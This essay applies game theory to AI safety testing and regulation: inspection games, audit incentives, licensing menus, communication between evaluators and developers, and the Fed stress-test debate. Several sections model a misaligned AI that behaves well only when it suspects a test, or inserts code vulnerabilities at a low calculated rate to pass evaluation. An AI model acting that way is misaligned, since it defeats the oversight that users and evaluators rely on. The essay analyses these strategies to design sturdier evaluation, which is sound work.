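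A check is less useful if the AI can randomise unpredictably. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, consider a customer who gains $20,000 from an honest robot and loses $100,000 to a dishonest one. If the robot can randomise this way, a check reveals only how often it is honest. The customer will trust any robot that is honest more than five times out of six, so its owner has no reason to make it more honest than that. But a customer who trusts such a robot barely breaks even and can't recover the cost of the check. She therefore doesn't pay for it, and the two sides don't do business.

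The check becomes useful again if the customer can choose to trust the robot only partly, for example by keeping her money somewhere harder to rob. The owner then has to make the robot honest about 88% of the time to win her full trust. This works only if the robot can't tell how far she trusts it. An evaluator could offer partial trust by allowing a small release before a full one, but the developer would know which release it was getting.

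### Hiding the test from the AI

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models a game between an AI and a person, called the principal, who wants to use it. The model has no developer. The AI may secretly have different goals from the principal's. She can run free tests that look exactly like real use and wipe the AI's memory between them, so the AI never knows whether it is in a test.

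A misaligned AI gains R by misbehaving in real use and loses 1 by behaving well there. Its actions in tests matter to it only because they affect whether the principal releases it. If it always misbehaves, it never gets released, and if it always behaves well, it gets released but achieves nothing it wants. Since it can't tell the occasions apart, the best it can do is to behave well at random. When the principal demands good behaviour in all N tests, the AI's best probability of behaving well each time is

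N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

When R is 1, a misaligned AI passes one test 25% of the time, three tests about 5% of the time, and ten tests about 0.04% of the time. The principal can therefore catch nearly every misaligned AI without making any commitments, provided she can run enough tests.

Commitment becomes essential if the AI remembers earlier tests. With commitment, the principal can draw the number of tests at random, so that the AI can't tell whether it is being tested. If every number from 0 to 99 is equally likely, an AI that misbehaves at the first opportunity is caught unless the draw is 0, which happens one time in 100. But a principal who draws 0 has to release an untested AI, and she would rather test it first. Chen and colleagues prove that without commitment, a principal facing such an AI can do no better than decide on her initial beliefs alone.

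The evaluator in the inspection example is tempted to skip a test, while this principal is tempted to add one. The result for AIs with memories doesn't imply that testing developers is hopeless too, even though a developer's staff remember past audits. The safety work in the inspection example stays in the model after release, whereas the AI that Chen and colleagues describe can behave well in the test and change its behaviour the next day.

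### Auditors who collect the fines

In the data-deletion game from *Governing AI Forgetting*, the players are again a company and an outside auditor. A number ε measures how much of the deletion the company leaves undone, so a larger ε means a worse job. The auditor runs *m* tests at a cost of *c* each and imposes a fine *p* if the company fails any of them. In the simplified version that the paper mostly uses, the chance of catching the company is 1 − e^(−mε). If the company can't see the auditor's plans, the auditor's best number of tests is

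m = ln(pε/c) / ε

as long as ε is larger than c/p, and zero otherwise. Suppose the fine is 20 and each test costs 1. If ε is 0.1, the auditor runs about seven tests and has a 50% chance of catching the company. If ε is 1, the violation is so easy to spot that three tests give a 95% chance. If ε is 0.05 or less, the auditor doesn't test at all, because the fines it could expect to collect wouldn't cover the cost.

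In this game a larger fine does improve compliance, partly because the company can adjust its effort by small amounts and partly because the auditor counts the fines as income, which makes testing more attractive. Each increase in the fine helps less than the one before. Letting the evaluator keep the fines would also make them effective in the inspection example, where the developer's violation rate would fall from 1/8 to 1/(8 + F), or 1/28 with a fine of 20. But an evaluator that earns income from fines has a reason to report failures that aren't there.

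The paper also proves that the auditor does better overall by announcing the number of tests in advance. It could always announce the number it would have chosen in secret, so announcing can't leave it worse off. But an auditor that cares a lot about income will announce fewer tests than it would have run in secret, and the company will then delete data less thoroughly. Announcing the number in advance helps the public in the inspection example because the evaluator there cares only about harm and the cost of testing.

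### Ways to keep the promise

The most direct way to remove the temptation to skip a test is to pay for it in advance. If a government buys 31 tests for every 100 models and the evaluator can't spend the money on anything else, the evaluator saves nothing by cancelling one. In the example with Alice and Bobble, Alice would always run the check if someone else paid her more than it cost. But Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues point out that someone paid to check will still be tempted to do a hasty job and keep some of the money.

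A legal duty to test has the same weakness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses Indian rules that require yearly independent audits of certain companies that hold personal data. In its example, an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and has an 80% chance of noticing a fault in a control it inspects. The chance of finding a particular fault is therefore 32% in one audit and about 69% over three.

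The book's numbers don't quite support its conclusion that the detection rate matters more than how often audits take place. An auditor who never missed a fault in an inspected control would find the fault 78% of the time over three audits, whereas doubling the number of audits to six would raise the figure to 90%. The better argument for improving detection is that automated checks can do so at almost no extra cost.

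An evaluator can also hand the testing to a separate team and reward it for completing tests, so that the team loses out if managers cancel one. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* notes that such delegation can restore the commitment to test but also allows collusion, because the team and the developer could both gain from recording a test that was never run.

Back-checks, in which someone else repeats a sample of the tests, make both laziness and collusion riskier. If a second team repeats one test in five, the penalty for a fake has to be more than five times what the first team saves by faking a test, so that faking loses more than it gains on average. Someone must also make sure that the back-checks happen, but they cost much less than the original tests because there are fewer of them.

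The best-known evidence on such arrangements comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a two-year experiment with 473 factories there. About half of the factories, picked at random, entered a new system that assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

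Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% actually did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met a standard. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between factories.

The researchers changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much each contributed. The old auditors' main problem was that they depended on the factories for work, rather than that they wanted to save the cost of a test, so the experiment is most relevant to systems like the EU's code of practice, under which AI companies appoint their own evaluators. A government institute with its own budget doesn't have this conflict of interest, though back-checks could still show whether it was testing properly. But repeating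 a test of an AI model may take weeks, and the second team would need access to the same version of the model.

### Licences that unsafe developers would decline

A regulator might do better to keep unsafe developers from applying at all. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) propose that the regulator charge each company that provides an AI model an entry fee and offer it a menu of licences. Each licence uses the company's test results to set the maximum price it can charge for its service, up to an overall cap. The regulator designs the menu so that only companies that follow the rules can expect to earn back the fee.

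One of their experiments uses a fee of 15 and a cap of 250. Suppose a licence pays 250 to a company that passes the test and nothing to one that fails. A company that breaks the rules and passes only 6% of the time expects to earn 15, which just covers its fee. A company that follows the rules and passes half the time expects to earn 125. The test can therefore make many mistakes and still separate the two. In the experiment, a model that identified birds partly from the photo's background never recovered the fee, while a model that relied less on the background reached the cap.

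Singh and colleagues prove that a menu can attract every compliant company and keep out every non-compliant one only if, roughly, any random mixture of non-compliant models also counts as non-compliant. Rules that combine several requirements often do not meet this condition.

For example, a rule might require a model to refuse at least 65% of dangerous requests about hazard A and 65% of those about hazard B. One model refuses 90% for A and 50% for B, and another does the reverse, so both fail. But a company that sends each request to one of the two at random will refuse 70% for each hazard and pass, without improving either model. The regulator could ban such mixtures, but it would reject some companies that meet the requirements honestly. It could instead set a single requirement for the average of the two hazards, but then a company could pass with good results on A and bad ones on B.

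Under licensing, the evaluator is also still tempted to skip tests. If only safe developers apply, every test finds nothing, and the evaluator has a reason to grant licences without testing. Unsafe developers that expected this would start to apply. The proposal assumes that the regulator sticks to its menu, so it needs commitment as much as the inspection example does. The entry fee could help if it paid for the test and the evaluator had to refund it whenever no test took place, because skipping the test would then save the evaluator nothing.

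The menu also works only on companies that know whether they comply and base their choices on expected profit. A developer that wrongly believed its model was safe would choose to pay the fee, and the regulator would have to rely on the test to catch the mistake.

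## Evaluators who do not respond to the developer

In the inspection example, the evaluator does badly because it would test less if it expected safe models. An evaluator that ignored developers would never test less for that reason, and it might do better.

People can call an evaluator non-strategic for three reasons. It may run the same tests every time out of habit. It may follow a fixed random rule, such as testing 40% of models, regardless of what developers do. Or it may interpret the results as if the developer had not prepared for the tests. An evaluator can do any one of these without the others, and each has very different consequences.

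### A fixed rate of testing

Suppose the evaluator in the inspection example always tests a random 20% of models. A developer that does the safety work earns 7, as before. A developer that skips it earns 10 if the evaluator doesn't test its model and nothing if it does, for an average of 8, so every developer skips the work. Per model, the evaluator loses an average of 0.2 on testing and 6.4 from the 80% of models it doesn't test, each of which loses it 8, for a total of 6.6.

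If the evaluator tests at a fixed rate of 40%, a developer that skips the work earns only 6 on average, so every developer does the work. The evaluator then loses only the 0.4 it spends on tests, compared with the 1 lost by the strategic evaluator in the last section.

| Evaluator | Fine for failing | Developer's average payoff from skipping the work | Developers that skip it | Evaluator's loss |
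|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate of 20% | 0 | 8 | All | 6.6 |
| Fixed rate of 20% | 6 | 6.8 | None | 0.2 |
| Fixed rate of 40% | 0 | 6 | None | 0.4 |
| Strategic, without commitment | 0 | 7 | 1 in 8 | 1 |

As the table shows, a fine of 6 is enough to restore safety work at the 20% rate. Skipping the work then earns 8 minus a fifth of 6, or 6.8, which is less than the 7 earned by doing it. Any fine above 5 would have this effect. Against the strategic evaluator, a fine of 6 would leave the violation rate at 1 in 8, because the evaluator would test less.

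When an evaluator tests at a fixed rate, harsher penalties deter the developer, as intuition suggests. Tsebelis's warning against treating a rational opponent like the weather does not apply here because the evaluator, like the weather, does not respond to what the developer does.

An institute that never reviews its testing rate might therefore deter developers as well as one that had made a commitment, provided that the rate was high enough. If the rate were too low, never reviewing it would be disastrous, since the institute would keep testing 20% of models even if every model it tested failed. It would do better to raise the rate after failures and never lower it after passes.

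The evaluator doesn't need to know the right rate exactly, but it should err on the high side. Testing 50% of models instead of 40% adds only 0.1 per model to the evaluator's loss. Testing 29% instead of 31% raises the loss from 0.31 to almost 6, because every developer stops doing the safety work. The work may also cost some developers more than the evaluator thinks. If it cost a developer 4.5 instead of 3, the developer would skip it at a 40% testing rate but do it at 50%.

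Developers also have to know the evaluator's testing rate. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), William Bianco objected that Tsebelis should have modelled a repeated game instead of a single encounter. Repetition helps a fixed rule work because developers can see whether the evaluator keeps to it, but they may learn slowly. If the true rate is 40%, there is about a one-in-six chance that the evaluator tests two or fewer of the first ten models. A developer relying on that record alone might conclude that it would be better off skipping the work. The evaluator can prevent this mistake by publishing the rate.

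### Habits that developers can predict

A 40% testing rate works only if developers can't tell which models the evaluator will test. If it always tests the first two of every five models it receives, developers that notice the pattern will do the safety work on those two and skip it on the other three. Testing still accounts for an average loss of 0.4 per model, but the evaluator also loses 8 on each of the three untested models, which raises its average loss to 5.2 per model. That is 13 times the loss of an evaluator that runs the same number of tests but chooses models at random.

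Always testing only the biggest companies' models would have a similar effect on small companies. In the two-hazard example, if evaluators always test for hazard A, developers leave B uncovered. These evaluators do badly because developers can predict the individual tests. Not responding to developers isn't a weakness in itself, as the fixed 40% rate shows.

Even a random rule can become predictable if the evaluator has a fixed number of tests. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an inspector with a limited number of inspections to spread over several periods. Suppose there are three periods and one inspection, and a violator who gets caught has to stop but faces no further penalty. The inspector's best rule gives each period an equal chance of being inspected. The inspector can commit to this rule by using a roulette wheel or another device whose odds people can verify.

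The other side then obeys the rules until the inspection has happened and breaks them in every period after that. Two violations follow if the inspection falls in the first period, one if it falls in the second, and none if it falls in the third. On average, there is one violation.

An institute that has ten models to examine but money for only four tests would have the same problem once developers knew it had used up its tests. It could avoid this by giving each model a separate 40% chance of being tested, although the number of tests would then vary. The chance of needing more than six tests is about 5%, so money for two extra tests would usually be enough.

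### Reading a clean result

An evaluator can choose its tests well and still misread the results. In the naïve safety case from Kovařík and colleagues, 1,000 tests that find no vulnerability cut the odds that a coding assistant is misaligned from even to below 1 in 20,000. That result depends on the assumption that a misaligned assistant inserts a vulnerability on a fixed 1% of tasks.

Kovařík and colleagues then let the assistant choose how often to misbehave. The company runs 1,000 tests, releases the assistant only if it finds no vulnerability, and afterwards uses it 10,000 times. In the simplest version, a misaligned assistant gains 1 for each vulnerability it inserts after release. It gains nothing from writing secure code or from staying unreleased. It can't tell tests from real use and remembers no earlier tasks, so it has to pick a single probability *p* of inserting a vulnerability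 and apply it to every task. It therefore maximises

(1 − p)^1,000 × 10,000p

This multiplies the chance of passing every test by the expected number of vulnerabilities the assistant would insert after release. The table gives the result for several values of *p*.

| Chance of a vulnerability on each task | Chance of passing all 1,000 tests | Vulnerabilities in 10,000 uses, if released | Average, counting assistants that fail as zero |
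|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.05% | 61% | 5 | 3.0 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 10 | 3.7 |
| 0.2% | 14% | 20 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004 |

The assistant's best rate for inserting vulnerabilities is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. At that rate, it passes about 37% of the time and inserts about 10 vulnerabilities after release.

After the same clean tests, the evaluator should now put the chance that the assistant is misaligned at about 27%, because 37 misaligned assistants pass for every 100 well-behaved ones (37/137). An evaluator that assumed a fixed 1% rate would underestimate this risk by a factor of several thousand.

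The tests are still useful because they catch 63% of misaligned assistants, and the others insert only about 10 vulnerabilities when they could have inserted 10,000. If the company ran 10,000 tests, a misaligned assistant would cut its rate to about 0.01% and insert only one vulnerability after release. But it would still pass about 37% of the time, so the extra tests would reduce the harm but wouldn't make a clean result better evidence of the assistant's goals.

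The 37% figure depends heavily on the assumption that writing secure code has zero payoff for the assistant. Suppose instead that each vulnerability after release had a payoff of 1 and each piece of secure code a payoff of −0.01. The assistant would then benefit from release only if it misbehaved on about 1% of tasks or more, and it would pass the 1,000 tests only about one time in 57,000. If the payoff for secure code were 0.01, the assistant would never risk writing a vulnerability.

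The calculation also assumes that the evaluator notices every vulnerability, that a well-behaved assistant never inserts one by mistake, and that a single failure prevents the release. Kovařík and colleagues consider what happens if some harmful code looks harmless to the evaluator. A misaligned assistant would then never write secure code, because it could do some damage on every task without risking detection.

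### When the assistant can recognise tests

If a misaligned assistant can recognise every test, it writes secure code in all 1,000 of them and inserts a vulnerability in each of the 10,000 real uses. A clean result then leaves the odds of misalignment unchanged at 50:50. The company still learns that the assistant can write secure code, which is useful if the company is mainly worried about incompetence.

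Kovařík and colleagues also discuss an assistant that only occasionally finds a clue proving whether it is in a test. Suppose that one real task in 100 contains such a clue and that tests never do. With 1,000 tests, the assistant's best strategy is to behave well unless it sees a clue. It then passes every test and inserts about 100 vulnerabilities after release, ten times as many as when tests and real use look identical. Adding more tests doesn't lower that number, because the assistant would pass those too.

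If instead 99 out of 100 tests contain a clue and real tasks never do, the assistant can infer that a task without a clue is probably real. Its best strategy is to insert a vulnerability in about 10% of those tasks. Only about ten of the 1,000 tests can catch it, so it again passes about 37% of the time. But it now inserts about 1,000 vulnerabilities after release. In this case, running more tests would reduce the harm.

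An evaluator therefore needs to know how its tests differ from real use before it can judge how much evidence a thousand clean results provide. Kovařík and colleagues warn against relying too much on such simple models. For example, if the assistant cannot tell tests from real use, a company could make the harm as small as it liked by running enough tests, but not once the assistant can find clues in real use that it is not being tested.

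### When the developer has prepared for the test

A pass is also weaker evidence of safety when the developer could prepare for the test. Suppose that before outside testing began, nine out of ten developers that protected their models against hazard A also protected them against hazard B, because careful safety teams worked on both. An evaluator that tested for A could then infer from a pass that the model had a 90% chance of being safe against B. If developers come to expect the test for A and all protect against A alone, an evaluator that still uses the 90% figure will overestimate how safe every passing model is against B.

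A developer's safety work normally stays in the model after release. For a developer, unlike the assistant, recognising the test therefore means knowing which hazards or questions the evaluator will choose.

The 37% figure doesn't apply to developers. The misaligned assistant gains from every vulnerability and loses nothing if the company refuses to release it. A developer gains only the money it saves on safety work and may lose a valuable launch. In the inspection example, a 63% chance of failure would cost the developer 6.3 on average, more than twice the 3 it could save. A developer with these payoffs would leave fewer flaws than the assistant, or none.

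A developer's gaps are also less random than the assistant's. If the safety team has done no work on biology, the model may fail nearly every biology test, and an evaluator could not tell this from a thousand clean results on hacking. The evaluator would learn more from one test on a neglected subject than from another thousand on the expected one.

### Regulators who copy one another

Some regulators may gradually adopt whatever seems to work for others, instead of calculating a best response or sticking to a rule. Evolutionary game theory studies players of this kind.

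Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, model four groups: users, developers, regulators and media commentators. A regulator can pay to enforce safety rules or do nothing. In the main examples, it earns 4 when a user adopts an AI product, for instance because a tax on sales pays for regulation. From time to time, a regulator compares itself with another one chosen at random and copies it with probability

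1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

where *d* is how much more the other regulator earns and β measures how strongly success influences copying. With β at 0.1, as in the paper's simulations, a regulator copies an equally successful peer half the time and one that earns 3.5 more about 59% of the time. Success gives a strategy only a slight advantage in each comparison, but the advantage adds up over many of them.

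The outcome depends on what the commentators investigate. If they report accurately on developers, users avoid unsafe products without regulators' help. Suppose enforcing the rules reduces a regulator's payoff from 4 to 3.5. Not enforcing them then becomes more common, but developers still make their products safe because users would reject unsafe ones.

If the commentators report accurately on regulators instead, users adopt AI only when they know a regulator is enforcing the rules. A regulator still earns 3.5 for enforcing them but nothing for staying idle, so enforcement spreads. Developers comply because the penalty of 1.5 is larger than the 0.5 they would save by ignoring safety. Balabanova and colleagues find that this outcome is stable in a wide range of cases, but not when enforcement costs 5 and users still get a small benefit from unsafe AI.

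These simulations have 100 regulators, but a single national institute has no peers to copy and doesn't usually earn more when people buy more AI products. The most useful lesson is probably that a regulator is more likely to keep testing if it loses money or support when the public learns it has stopped.

In the game that Ishikawa and Fontanari study, inspectors earn a reward for each crime they catch. Inspecting yields a net gain only if the crime rate is higher than the cost of an inspection divided by this reward, which is 25% for a cost of 1 and a reward of 4. When inspectors are very rare compared with citizens, the starting crime rate largely determines the outcome. If it is above 25%, all the inspectors start inspecting and crime dies out. If it is below 25%, inspectors copy their idle colleagues until nobody inspects, and then everyone turns to crime. A population that starts below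 the threshold can therefore end up with more crime than one that starts above it.

This happens because once every inspector has stopped inspecting, there is nobody still inspecting for the others to copy. A real institute could start testing again. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) may describe that situation better, because in its model only the people under inspection copy one another, while the inspector sees the crime rate and chooses its best response. Crime and inspection then settle at a stable level between the extremes. But an AI evaluator would find it hard to observe the violation rate, since it doesn't know about the unsafe models it failed to test.

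*Trust or Check?* (2026) models the regulator as a fixed level of punishment, while users and developers adapt to each other over repeated encounters. In this model, stronger punishment makes safe development more attractive in the long run, just as a fine does when the testing rate is fixed. A researcher who assumes a fixed regulator should therefore be careful about recommending heavier penalties to a government whose regulator can cut its testing.

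In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), the language models GPT-4o and Mistral Large played users, developers and regulators. When users couldn't see a regulator's reputation, the evolutionary theory usually predicted that users would trust AI while developers and regulators made no effort. GPT-4o's users mostly refused to trust it instead, and its regulators enforced the rules more often when the reward for catching unsafe developers was higher. Mistral Large gave different results from GPT-4o. These results are weak evidence about real regulators, but they show that the theory's predictions depend on the assumption that players copy successful strategies.

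### Evaluators with few staff and little information

One might object that real evaluators have too few staff and know too little to act strategically. A team with less than a week to examine a model won't spend that time working out the developer's best response.

This is probably true, but a fixed random rule requires little calculation. The evaluator needs a way to draw at random and a rough upper estimate of what a developer could save by skipping safety work, relative to the value of the release. It doesn't have to work out what each developer has done.

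*Recursive Inspection Games* proves that the inspector's best rule is the same whether or not it later learns about the violations it missed. The rule depends on how many periods and inspections remain, and on how the penalty compares with the gain from a violation. The proof requires the penalty to be proportional to that gain.

A staff shortage is more serious when it keeps the testing rate too low to deter developers from skipping the safety work. If an institute can test only one model in five, developers in the inspection example will always skip it, however well the institute understands their motives. The institute needs either more testers or a fine above 5. The fine can make up for the missing testers here because the institute is already testing as many models as it can. But the institute must keep testing at that rate after developers improve and the tests stop finding problems.

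Missing expertise is harder to work around. If the institute's staff know how to test for hacking but not for biology, they can't include a biology test in the draw. Developers may be able to guess this from the specialists it employs. Borrowing a few biologists for part of the year would then help more than any improvement in how the institute randomises its hacking tests.

With little effort, evaluators can also ask the developer which tests it knew about beforehand and treat good results on those as weaker evidence. The developer has a reason to understate what it knew, so the evaluator might instead assume that the developer expected any test the evaluator had used before.

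## How common expectations about tests could form

An evaluator could try to make sure that it and the developer expect the same thing, instead of guessing what the developer expected. In the two-hazard example, a shared expectation of an even draw could last, but a shared expectation of test A would be unstable unless the evaluator had bound itself to run that test.

### From private belief to common knowledge

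Suppose a government institute has always tested models for hazard A, but its director now decides to toss a coin to choose between testing for A and B. A developer's head of safety has heard rumours and thinks a test for B has become likely. This private belief may be right, but the institute doesn't know about it and can't plan around it.

Then someone leaks the director's memo to the developer. Both sides now know the policy, which makes it mutual knowledge. But the institute hasn't heard about the leak, so it assumes the developer still expects test A and has covered only A. Its staff are tempted to skip the coin flip and test for B. A developer that anticipates this might cover B alone. If the staff do test for B, the model passes and hazard A reaches the public, even though both sides knew the policy.

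If the director announces the coin-toss policy at a meeting with the developer, the policy becomes common knowledge. The institute knows that the developer knows it, the developer knows that the institute knows this, and so on without end. Neither side has to think through these levels, because each heard the announcement and saw the other hear it. A common expectation has the same structure, but it can turn out to be wrong because it concerns what the evaluator will do in the future.

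Two players can reach an equilibrium under weaker conditions than these. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995), Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger proved that it is enough for both players to be rational and for each to know the payoffs, that the other is rational, and what the other expects. After the leak, the institute is wrong about what the developer expects, so the last condition is not met.

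### What to share and what to keep back

A developer can know some parts of a testing policy without knowing the others, and it will use each part differently.

| What the developer learns | Example | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | The test will be on biology or hacking | Work on those two and neglect fraud |
| Methods | Experts will question the model for two days | Prepare for long conversations as well as single requests |
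| Pass mark | The model must refuse 95% of dangerous requests | Stop improving soon after 95% |
| Exact items | The 200 requests that the staff will send | Train the model to refuse those 200 |
| Probability of each test | Biology and hacking each have a 50% chance | Cover both, if the work is cheap enough |

Both sides can gain when the evaluator tells the developer how likely each test is. Suppose the evaluator tosses a fair coin to choose between tests A and B, but the developer is 90% sure it will be test A. The developer covers only hazard A and expects to earn 6. It actually earns 2 on average, and half the time a model with hazard B uncovered reaches the public. If the evaluator explains the odds, the developer covers both hazards and earns 4, and no hazardous model is released.

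Telling the developer how the coin landed helps only the developer, because it has the same effect as announcing the test. The developer's payoff rises from 4 to 7, and the untested hazard reaches the public.

It is harder to say whether an evaluator should reveal its pass mark. If the mark is secret, a developer whose model refuses 96% of dangerous requests might keep improving it for fear that the mark is 98%. But a developer whose model refuses 90% of them might wrongly assume that the mark is 99.9% and give up on a useful product that needed only a little more work.

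### Which announcements a developer should believe

An evaluator that hasn't committed to a plan can still say what it intends to do. Economists call this cheap talk, because making the announcement takes no money or effort and nobody has to keep to it. *Cheap Talk* (1996), by Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin, explains a check that Farrell proposed, which asks whether the speaker would still want to do what it announced if the listener believed the announcement and acted on it.

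An evaluator's announcement that "We will test for A" fails this check. If the developer believes it, the developer will cover only A. The evaluator would then do better to test for B, because a test for A would let the unsafe model through and a test for B would block it. The developer can work this out too, so it has no reason to believe the announcement.

"We will draw evenly" passes, because once the developer has covered both hazards, the evaluator has nothing to gain by changing the odds.

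The developer covers both hazards in every Nash equilibrium of this example. Let *p* be the probability that the evaluator runs test A. If *p* were above 0.7, the developer would cover only A, but the evaluator would then switch to test B, so *p* can't be above 0.7 in equilibrium. The same argument with the hazards swapped rules out anything below 0.3. At exactly 0.7, covering only A is as good for the developer as covering both, but if the developer covered only A even occasionally, the evaluator would again switch to B. The same holds at 0.3 for covering only B. Between 0.3 and 0.7, covering both is the developer's best choice, so any value of *p* from 0.3 to 0.7 is possible in equilibrium.

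However, the evaluator is indifferent between keeping to the even draw and departing from it, so a small inconvenience could change its choice. Suppose that running test B lowers the evaluator's payoff by 1, while running test A still doesn't lower it. If the developer always covered both hazards, the evaluator would always choose test A, and the developer would then stop covering B.

If releasing hazard B causes a harm of 20, then in the only equilibrium, the evaluator tests for A 70% of the time and the developer covers only A 5% of the time. Running test A then exposes the evaluator to an average harm of 1 (5% of 20), which equals the price of test B. The model reaches the public with hazard B uncovered about 3.5% of the time. This gap in coverage is small, but it grows if test B becomes more expensive.

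Evaluators can also tell developers what they know. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied this kind of communication in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Suppose that a hazard's seriousness is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and that only the evaluator knows the number. The developer wants its safety effort to match the seriousness, while the evaluator always wants the effort to be higher by *b*. If the developer believed exact figures, the evaluator would exaggerate each one by *b*, so the developer can't trust them.

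Rough categories can still be credible. In this version of the model, the largest number of categories that a developer can believe is the largest whole number N for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1

If *b* is 0.02, the evaluator can use five categories. If *b* is 0.1, it can use only two: "minor" for hazards below 0.3 and "serious" for hazards above. The developer responds to "minor" with an effort of 0.15 and to "serious" with an effort of 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. An evaluator that knows of a hazard at 0.2 would like an effort of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it has no reason to call the hazard serious. If *b* is 0.25 or more, the developer should ignore what the evaluator says.

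A short list of priorities, like the one AISI publishes, may be easier to believe than a detailed ranking of dangers, but only if the developer and the evaluator want roughly similar things. A developer that cares only about passing will use the list to guess the tests, even if the evaluator is honest about the dangers.

### Focal points, conventions and repeated contact

People sometimes reach a common expectation without any announcement. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such an obvious choice a focal point. It works when both people want to make the same choice and the same option stands out to both.

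The choice between test A and test B doesn't meet the first condition, because if hacking is the obvious thing to test, developers will cover it, and the evaluator then has a reason to test something less obvious. But the two sides want to agree on the odds. Any odds between 30% and 70% would work in the example, and 50% stands out. A developer that knew only that an institute picked between two tests at random would probably guess 50%, and it would cover both hazards even if its guess was somewhat off.

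Precedent can also make one option stand out. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis described conventions as habits that people follow because they expect others to, even though a different habit would have worked as well. Driving on the right is the usual example. Nobody wants to break such a convention while everyone else follows it.

Some arrangements between developers and evaluators could become conventions in this sense, such as how a developer hands over a version of the model without safeguards, or how the evaluator reports its results. Always testing for hazard A would not be a convention, because an evaluator that noticed developers neglecting hazard B would want to test for B instead. Precedent is also ambiguous. After five hacking tests in a row, one developer might conclude that the evaluator always tests hacking, while another might conclude that it tests whatever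 worries the government most that year.

Published standards avoid this ambiguity if they are clear and the evaluator follows them. Everyone can read them and knows that others can too. But a standard creates a common expectation only about what it contains. The EU's code, for example, specifies when companies should bring in outside evaluators but not how likely each test is. The White House's private briefings could create common knowledge between officials and the companies that attended, but a company that wasn't invited can't know what the others heard.

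Repeated contact can give an evaluator a reason to run whichever test it draws. In the earlier version where test B costs 1, suppose the evaluator has promised to choose between tests A and B by a fair coin flip, and flips the coin in front of the developer before each release. Keeping the promise costs it 0.5 per release on average. If the coin picks B and the evaluator runs A anyway, it saves 1 on that release. But the developer sees this and stops trusting the promise, and the two sides return to the equilibrium in which the evaluator loses 1 per release. The evaluator then loses an extra 0.5 on every later release, so it will keep its promise if it expects more than two further releases and doesn't know which will be the last.

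This depends on the developer seeing the draw. If it saw only which tests the evaluator ran, it might need many releases to tell cheating from luck. An institute with an uncertain budget or a new director every year may also care too little about later releases.

### The Federal Reserve's bank stress tests

American bank regulators have argued for years about how much to reveal about a test. Every year, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates how much the largest banks would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. Since 2020, the results have helped determine how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) each bank must hold. Banks usually prefer to hold less capital, so they have a reason to look safe in the test.

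The scenario describes the recession with 28 variables, such as unemployment and house prices. A set of 21 models then uses the scenario and each bank's data to project losses and revenues. Under the old system, the Fed published the scenario by February 15 and applied it to what banks had held on the previous December 31, so banks saw the final scenario too late to change the holdings being tested. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains that from 2019 the Fed also released some information about the models' structure, their most important variables and the losses they predicted on hypothetical loans, but not the complete models.

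Banks found the results of the Fed's stress tests hard to predict. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the equations, variables and coefficients of every model, and to invite public comments each year on the scenario and on any important change to the models. Hintze (2026) attributes the reform partly to a 2024 lawsuit over the secret models. According to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*, the Fed had previously resisted such openness because it might make the tests less meaningful.

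In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) settled that year's scenarios and kept banks' existing capital requirements in place until 2027, when it could use models that took public comments into account. On September 30 the Federal Reserve (2026) finalized the reforms by a 6–1 vote (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The final rules are largely the same as the proposals, according to a Brazilian report, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* (TNOnline). From 2028 the Fed will average each bank's two latest results, and it expects the package to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements.

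The Fed's staff argue for publishing its models in *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025). Outside experts can find mistakes in a published model, and the public can see that the Fed treats banks fairly. A bank can also work out how a new line of business would affect its capital requirement. The Fed's proposal adds that banks might lend more if they were less uncertain about that requirement.

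Governor Michael Barr cast the only vote against the proposal. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he argues that banks will move into assets whose risks the Fed's models underestimate. If many banks choose the same assets, the financial system becomes more fragile. He also expects banks to complain about models that overestimate their losses and stay quiet about models that underestimate them, so public comments would gradually make the test easier. The Fed also can't take the details back if publishing them turns out to be a mistake. FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes* quotes his comparison of full transparency with "handing out ... the test in advance".

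The two sides agree on some of the dangers. The Fed accepts in its proposal that banks could arrange their assets to suit the models, and that risks could build up where the models are weak. It concludes that the benefits are larger, but Barr points out that it didn't try to estimate how much gaming would lower banks' capital. The Fed's conclusion is therefore a judgement, as is Barr's. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Barr, 2026), he took the decision to leave capital requirements unchanged as a sign that the tests were already stagnating, but one delay during the change to a new system is only weak evidence of that.

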